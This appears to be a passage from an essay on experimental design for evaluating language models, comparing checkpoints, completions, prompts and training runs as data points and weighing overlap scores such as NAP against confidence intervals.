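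The spacing of the checkpoints is a reason to doubt that they are completely independent. The 30 checkpoints of the larger models were 1,000 training steps apart. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family of models from the same institute, whose seven-billion-parameter version processed about 4 million tokens per step and 5.93 trillion in total. At that rate, two neighbouring checkpoints near the end would share more than 99.9% of their training. Their scores can still differ, because small changes in the weights can change close decisions, but the checkpoints cannot differ in anything that training established earlier.

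Ettinger and colleagues used Heineman and colleagues' method to choose benchmarks for developing Olmo 3. They tested the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and dropped some benchmarks that were too noisy. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, on which models usually oscillated between predicting the more common answer and the less common one.

Sampling more completions does not always remove the scatter between checkpoints, as BoolQ shows. When a checkpoint is slightly more likely to answer "yes", many answers change together, so their errors do not cancel out. The same could happen with clarifying questions if one checkpoint were generally more hesitant than the next. Sampling 10,000 completions would measure that checkpoint's rate of clarifying questions very precisely, but the rate would still differ from its neighbours'.

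Averaging neighbouring checkpoints does reduce noise. Heineman and colleagues checked how often small models ranked pairs of training datasets in the same order as large models, based on average scores over 30 tasks. Agreement rose from 68.9% to 71.3% when they averaged the final checkpoints of both the small and large models. They note that this reduces only one of many sources of noise. On a single-case graph, averaging checkpoints would also raise NAP in much the same way as a larger batch, without adding a new run.

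A finer score also produces a smoother curve. On a set of mathematics problems, scoring the probability of the correct answer instead of counting exact matches raised the ratio of the spread between models to the noise between checkpoints from about 2 to almost 90.

### A convincing curve on a fixed set of questions

Developers often compare two training methods by plotting both scores against training steps. If one curve stays above the other, its method looks better. Wang argues that this is not enough in theory, because both methods are tested on the same questions at every step, so the curves cannot show how the result would vary with other questions.

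Suppose, as an extreme case, that one model correctly answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and another answers 52, and that each gives the same answers every time it is tested. Their curves would be two flat lines that never touch, with a NAP of 100%. But if each model's successes were scattered at random over the questions, its score would vary with a standard deviation of five from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of two is almost no evidence that the second model is better.

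Wang then examines a real comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two runs start from the same checkpoint, and one scores higher at every later step shown. Wang tests the lead with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws 500 tasks from the original 500, and some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.

When each run gets its own redrawn set of tasks, the ranking reverses in many draws, and one run's lead over the other looks meaningless. When both runs get the same redrawn tasks, the lead is 1.7 standard errors, and a lead at least that large would arise by chance in about 9% of comparisons between equally good runs. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raises the lead to 3.5 standard errors, which would arise by chance in about one in 2,000 such comparisons.

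The curve was right about these two runs, but only the paired and averaged analysis could establish that. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between repeated answers to the same task, which averaging reduces. Wang estimates that the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error. At that ratio, averaging five independent sets of answers should raise 1.7 to about 3.6, close to the observed 3.5. Neighbouring checkpoints therefore served almost as well here as fresh answers from one model. Wang accepts the training curve as a guide when variation between answers dominates like this.

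The opposite may be true for a behaviour such as asking clarifying questions. In phase B of the main invented example, all the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. Two training curves measured on the same ten prompts could stay far apart while giving very little evidence about behaviour on an eleventh.

### One run or several

Even 3.5 standard errors support a claim only about new tasks. Each training method had one run, and a second run with a different random seed might have turned out differently. Redrawing the tasks cannot show whether it would have, because every redrawn set is tested on the same two series of weights.

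Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their *training seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. If a significance test based on questions covered all the uncertainty, about 5% of these pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. Significant differences were more common than that on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge, and less common on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. A developer who used only the question-based test on Natural Questions would therefore sometimes credit a new training method with an improvement that came from the seed.

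Unlike a sampling seed, a training seed can change the answers to many questions at once, so adding questions may not average out its effect. Wang still advises against simply judging a difference by the variation between training seeds, because that variation does not correspond to the statistical standard. Some seeds could make training fail completely, and two runs of the same method would then differ very significantly. Testing across questions and comparing seeds measure different things, so a claim about a training method needs an adequate range of questions and several runs.

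For a claim about what a training change does across runs, the natural data point is a whole run. Suppose a developer trains five models with extra examples of clarifying questions and five without, each with its own seed, and plots each model's rate of clarifying questions over one batch of responses. The runs have no meaningful order, so if the examples have no effect, the runs are exchangeable and the probability that all five treated models score higher than all five untreated ones is 1/252. Plotting ten checkpoints from each model would put 100 points on the graph but leave that probability unchanged.

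This is a group comparison rather than a single-case experiment, since every run produces a different model. It also takes a lot of computation. Ten runs would take about 11,500 hours of processor time, based on the average for the small models that Heineman and colleagues trained, and almost no one has the resources to retrain the largest models.

### Reversing an intervention made in training

A developer cannot withdraw training the way they can delete a sentence from a prompt. The simplest substitute is to reload the checkpoint from before the intervention. The rate of the behaviour will then match the baseline, but the match proves no more than withdrawal does for stateless calls, because the reloaded weights never received the intervention. It shows that the tests and the server still work as before.

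A closer equivalent is to continue training from the last B checkpoint without the special examples. If the rate falls back towards the baseline, the behaviour seems to depend on continued exposure to those examples. If it stays high, the model may have retained what it learned, so the result doesn't count against the intervention. Training the model on examples of the opposite behaviour will probably lower the rate, but that shows only that the second intervention works.

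Branching gives a clearer test. The developer continues training from one checkpoint, using the special examples in one branch and ordinary data in another, and keeps everything else the same. The ordinary branch shows what would have happened without the intervention, which a single-case analyst normally has to forecast from the baseline trend. Ettinger and colleagues released all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers can create branches without repeating the earlier training. Several branches with different seeds would show whether the effect is reliable for that checkpoint, though they would all share any peculiarities of the checkpoint.

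A developer who can complete several training runs can adapt the multiple baseline design by introducing the examples at a different step in each. If the rate of the behaviour changes in every run only after the examples are introduced, an ordinary milestone in training is an unlikely explanation. But the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the weights, usually changes during training. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, it fell to a tenth of its peak during the main stage. Examples introduced late would therefore move the weights less than the same examples introduced early, and a weak effect in the last run might be due to the learning rate schedule rather than the examples. A parallel branch trained on ordinary data from each starting point would have the same learning rate, so comparing the two branches would separate the effect of the examples from that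 of the schedule.

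## Matching the data point to the claim

A study can have far more checkpoints than training runs, and the other kinds of data point raise the same problem. An experimenter plots completions or batches but usually wants to draw conclusions about a kind of request, a model or language models in general.

### The unit observed and the unit of the conclusion

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three units. The *unit of observation* is a single response to a single item in a single session. The *experimental unit* is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, such as the model in a comparison of several models, or the prompt condition in a study of how one model reacts to different prompts. The *unit of analysis* is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. If a researcher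 queries each of several models 20 times and averages each model's answers, the unit of analysis is the model, even though each model supplied 20 observations.

Biologists have long argued about what counts as a data point. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, imagine a researcher who believes that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one brain of each sex five times gives ten numbers, and so does weighing five brains of each sex once. Only the second design can test the belief, and no analysis can repair the first. Replicating the wrong unit is a common mistake. In a random sample of 200 animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring, 22% replicated the right unit, 46% did not, and the rest gave too little information to judge.

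Lazic and colleagues allow a sequence of observations on one subject to count as genuine replication, as in an N-of-1 trial, under three conditions. The researcher must assign each observation period to a treatment independently and at random, apply the treatment separately each time, and prevent the periods from influencing one another. Drawing lots for the order meets the first condition, and stateless calls easily meet the third. The second is harder to meet because the experimenter in the invented example pastes the same sentence into every B prompt, so any peculiarity of that sentence affects all the B points.

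### When many completions count as one unit

In *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a comment on Lazic and colleagues, Jordan (2018) explains that whether repeated measurements are pseudoreplicates depends on the claim. Repeated measurements of one mouse under two treatments are independent samples of that mouse's possible responses, but they become pseudoreplicates when the researcher uses them to draw conclusions about mice in general.

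Suppose the model in the invented example produces 1,000 completions to the request for a speech, each in a stateless call with a new seed, and asks a clarifying question in 400 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 40% plus or minus 3 points, which is valid for this model on this prompt at these settings. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that such completions may be independent draws from the model's output distribution. But he considers it an error to analyse 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants, because they all come from the same weights and training. For a claim about language models in general, the completions amount to one unit, which provides no estimate of how much models differ, so no valid interval can be calculated from them.

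Claims about a kind of request fall between these extremes. Jordan compares measuring ten people from each of ten families with measuring 100 people picked at random from a city. Relatives resemble one another, so the first sample contains less information about the city. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the loss, called the *design effect*:

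design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of completions per prompt and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. In the baseline of the invented example, ρ is 0.04 ÷ 0.16, or 0.25. With ten completions to each of ten prompts, the design effect is 3.25, so the 100 completions give about as much information as 31 completions to 31 different prompts. In phase B all the variance lies between prompts, so the design effect is 10 and the 100 completions give only as much information as ten completions to ten different prompts. Ignoring the design effect would make the standard error for the B rate too small by a factor of 3.2. Lin warns of errors by a factor of three or more. No correction is needed if the claim concerns only those ten prompts.

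Some AI safety researchers already count this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their completions as one unit. Counting each row of data separately would have inflated the sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold. The rule is easy to break, though. The same paper reports one statistic by prompt when the statistic is introduced and by row when it is reused.

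Claims about models in general need many models, and the sources differ on how many. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin suggests at least 20 for some methods, doubts that any single cutoff works everywhere, and treats results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) adds that models are not independent, so even 50 may provide less evidence than 50 independent ones would. It considers generalising to the same model with the same settings and similarly chosen prompts safe, which is about as far as most single-case experiments can generalise.

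Studying one subject intensively is still respectable science. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that vision scientists routinely publish results from two or three observers. However, they also quote a vision scientist who explains that observers differ little on such measurements. Language models often differ a lot, as Haase and colleagues found for originality. Repeating the invented experiment on a second model is therefore a second single-case experiment, and its result may well be different.

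### The invented example scored four ways

The invented experiment, with ten completions to each of the ten prompts in each phase, gives the following results. Adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't produce a new checkpoint, so the last row is based on a different hypothetical case, in which a developer trains the model to ask more questions and tests one checkpoint before the training and one after.

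| Data point | Points per phase | NAP | PND |
|---|---|---|---|
| One completion | 100 | 65% | 0% |
| Per-prompt rate | 10 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Batch rate, each of the ten prompts once | 10 | 99.5% | usually 100% |
| Checkpoint | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The rates are 20% and 50% in every row. The first two results show that averaging ten completions into a per-prompt rate lowers NAP even though it removes noise. Sorting the 100 pairs of prompts by type shows why. Each type contains 25 pairs, and the last two columns give B's wins, counting each tie as half a win.

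| Prompt in A | Prompt in B | Wins, per-prompt rates | Wins, single completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (0%) | Complete (0%) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Complete (0%) | Incomplete (100%) | 25 | 25 |
| Incomplete (40%) | Complete (0%) | 0 | 7.5 |
| Incomplete (40%) | Incomplete (100%) | 25 | 20 |
| All 100 pairs | | 62.5 | 65 |

The third row compares a request for a speech in A with a unit conversion in B. With single completions, B loses the 40% of these pairs in which the A completion contains a question and ties the rest. With per-prompt rates, B loses every pair. Averaging makes this irrelevant comparison more decisive, and the harm is slightly greater than the gain in the fourth row.

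Batches that contain every prompt once avoid these mismatches. Every B batch has a rate of exactly 50%, and an A batch can tie with it only if all five incomplete requests draw a question, which has about a 1% chance of happening. However, a single tie drops PND from 100% to zero, and with ten baseline batches the chance of at least one tie is about 10%.

The two checkpoints have the highest score but the least evidence to support it. A single pair can only give a NAP of 0%, 50% or 100%, and if the training did nothing, NAP would still be 100% about half the time. According to the CEC Division for Research, the reason for asking for five values per phase is to allow for trend and variability, which a single value cannot show.

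None of the four scores shows that the model's behaviour changed completely on five prompts and not at all on the other five. The model now asks whenever something is missing and never otherwise, which is a more useful finding than any of the NAPs.

### What each data point can support

| Data point | Claim it supports | What must vary between points | Commonest false impression |
|---|---|---|---|
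| One completion to one prompt | How often this model shows the behaviour on this prompt | The sampling seed | The model is erratic, or the effect is weak |
| Per-prompt rate | Which requests change, and by how much | The prompt | The intervention backfires on some requests |
| Batch rate, same prompts | The average change on those prompts | The sampling seed | Other prompts would give the same result |
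| Batch rate, new prompts each time | The average change for requests of that kind | The prompts and the sampling seed | Every request changes by the average amount |
| Checkpoint | How the behaviour develops in one training run | The weights, through further training | Thirty checkpoints are as good as thirty runs |
| Whole model | The effect of a training method, or a tendency among models | The training seed, or the model | Each model is an independent witness |

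Readers can use the third column as a quick test of someone else's graph. If every point used the same wording, temperature or model, the scatter doesn't show how the result would change with a different one. The experimenter may still have good reasons to expect the result to hold, but those reasons must come from outside the graph.

### Overlap criteria or a confidence interval

Even so, scoring overlap may be unnecessary for a language model. Single-case researchers long relied on graphs partly because the usual statistical tests did not suit their data. *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* explains that such data violate the assumptions of independent observations and random sampling from a normal distribution. Stateless calls with new seeds are independent by construction and cost very little, so the experimenter can count the questions in each phase,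 subtract one rate from the other and report a confidence interval. For the ten invented prompts, 100 completions per phase give a rise of 30 percentage points, plus or minus 7.

That interval stays the same however the experimenter groups the completions, so Pustejovsky's objection to nonoverlap indices does not apply to it. *Slope Identification and Decision Making* cites a body of evidence that judging graphs by eye is unreliable, and links this evidence to a growing openness to alternatives among behaviour analysts, who have long rejected statistics.

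A confidence interval for NAP does not answer the objection. The formula in *Effect size definitions* requires the points in each phase to be independent and to come from the same distribution. With 100 single completions per phase and a NAP of 65%, the interval runs from 57% to 72%. On the Tau scale, which for single completions is the difference in rates, that is 14 to 44 percentage points. If each completion had its own randomly drawn prompt, the ordinary interval for the difference in rates would be 17 to 43 points. Anyone whose data meet the requirements for the NAP interval can calculate the ordinary interval instead, which is in units readers already understand.

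Defenders of visual analysis can reply that measuring an effect is only part of its purpose. Kratochwill, Horner and colleagues (2021), in *Single-case design standards*, recommend using it to verify that a study meets the design standards and to examine how the study ran. An invented fault shows the value of this. Suppose the added sentence does nothing, but the server slows down throughout the experiment, and the recording software discards more and more of the long direct answers. With 100 recorded completions per point, the rates of clarifying questions might be:

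| Phase | Rates in order of time (%) | Level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 14, 20, 26, 32 | 20 |
| B | 38, 44, 50, 56, 62 | 50 |

The usual interval for the difference between two proportions is 24 to 36 points, the same as if the rates had stayed at 20% and 50% throughout. The graph shows the problem, because the data form a single straight line that continues unchanged through the phase change. NAP and PND are both 100%, so they don't reveal the problem any more than the interval does. The example therefore supports plotting the data but not relying on overlap scores.

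The same distinction applies to mixed prompts. A graph reveals them only if the experimenter plots the prompts separately, and a table of per-prompt rates would reveal them just as well. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) similarly recommends reporting the distribution for each item, not only an average, when scores vary between raters or runs.

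The defenders' best point is that repeated demonstrations guard against coincidence. An interval for one AB contrast would be just as narrow if the provider had replaced the model between the phases. Withdrawal helps rule this out, but it is part of the design, so an experimenter can include it and still report an interval for each change. *Single-case intervention research in the health sciences* recommends randomisation and replication together with suitable statistical methods, and these do not conflict.

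For stateless calls, the critics are right that experimenters should use the difference in rates and its interval, rather than the NAP bands, to decide whether a change is large. The defenders are right that experimenters also need a graph in time order and either several reversals or a random order, because no interval accounts for a fault that nobody noticed. The critics' case is weaker for conversation turns and checkpoints, where neighbouring points depend on each other and the simple interval is too narrow.

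Overlap also remains useful when actual use, rather than the experimenter, determines the batch size. Suppose a user sends the model ten varied requests a day. A NAP of 92% at k = 10 then means that a day with the added sentence would bring more clarifying questions than a day without it in about 92% of comparisons, counting ties as half. This describes the user's experience in a way that the interval for the rates doesn't.

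Researchers who study perception already combine the two approaches. *When Average is Over* describes a tradition in which a researcher plots one person's data, often with confidence intervals, judges the result by a test or by eye, and treats each further participant as a replication. Intervals on the points would also have revealed that the server was slowing. In phase A, batches of 100 completions to the same ten prompts should have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, but the five invented values have one of 9.5. Points that vary much more than sampling alone would produce suggest drift, and points that vary much less suggest repeated seeds.

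### What to fix before collecting data

Language model data are so easy to collect that an experimenter can try dozens of prompts, temperatures and batch sizes and report only the combination that worked. Lin therefore recommends registering the plan in advance, in two stages. The researcher first registers how the prompts will be developed and tested, then adds the final protocol before running the main experiment. In the plan, the researcher should name one main comparison and label the others as exploratory, and in the report, should disclose the prompts they tried and dropped. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* likewise treats the choice of experimental unit as part of planning.

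A plan for a larger version of the invented experiment might read as follows:

- Unit: the claim is about requests from users of one product, so the prompt is the unit of analysis and the conclusion does not extend to other models.
- Prompts: the experimenter draws 40 at random from the product's past requests, and two people mark which are incomplete before the model sees any of them.
- Batch size: each data point contains one completion to every prompt, so k is 40, and twenty data points require 800 completions.
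- Temperature: both conditions use the product's own setting, and the plan records the exact model version and the dates.
- Seeds: every completion gets a new one.
- Order: the experimenter draws lots to decide which ten of the twenty points include the added sentence.
- Threshold for "obvious": the whole 95% interval for the rise, calculated from the 40 per-prompt changes, must lie above 10 percentage points.

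The threshold in the last item is the smallest rise for which the experimenter would keep the sentence. If the 40 prompts vary as much as the original ten, the interval should run from about 20 to 40 points, and the effect would pass. A true rise of 15 points would probably fail, even if the batches separated cleanly on the graph.

The plan also needs a rule for when to stop sampling. The software engineering guidelines accept either a calculation of statistical power or a check that the results have settled as runs accumulate, and Lin suggests sampling until the interval reaches a chosen width. Here the rule has to be based on the number of prompts, because unlimited completions to the same 40 prompts would narrow the interval only from about ±10.2 points to ±9.6, while doubling the number of prompts would narrow it to about ±7.
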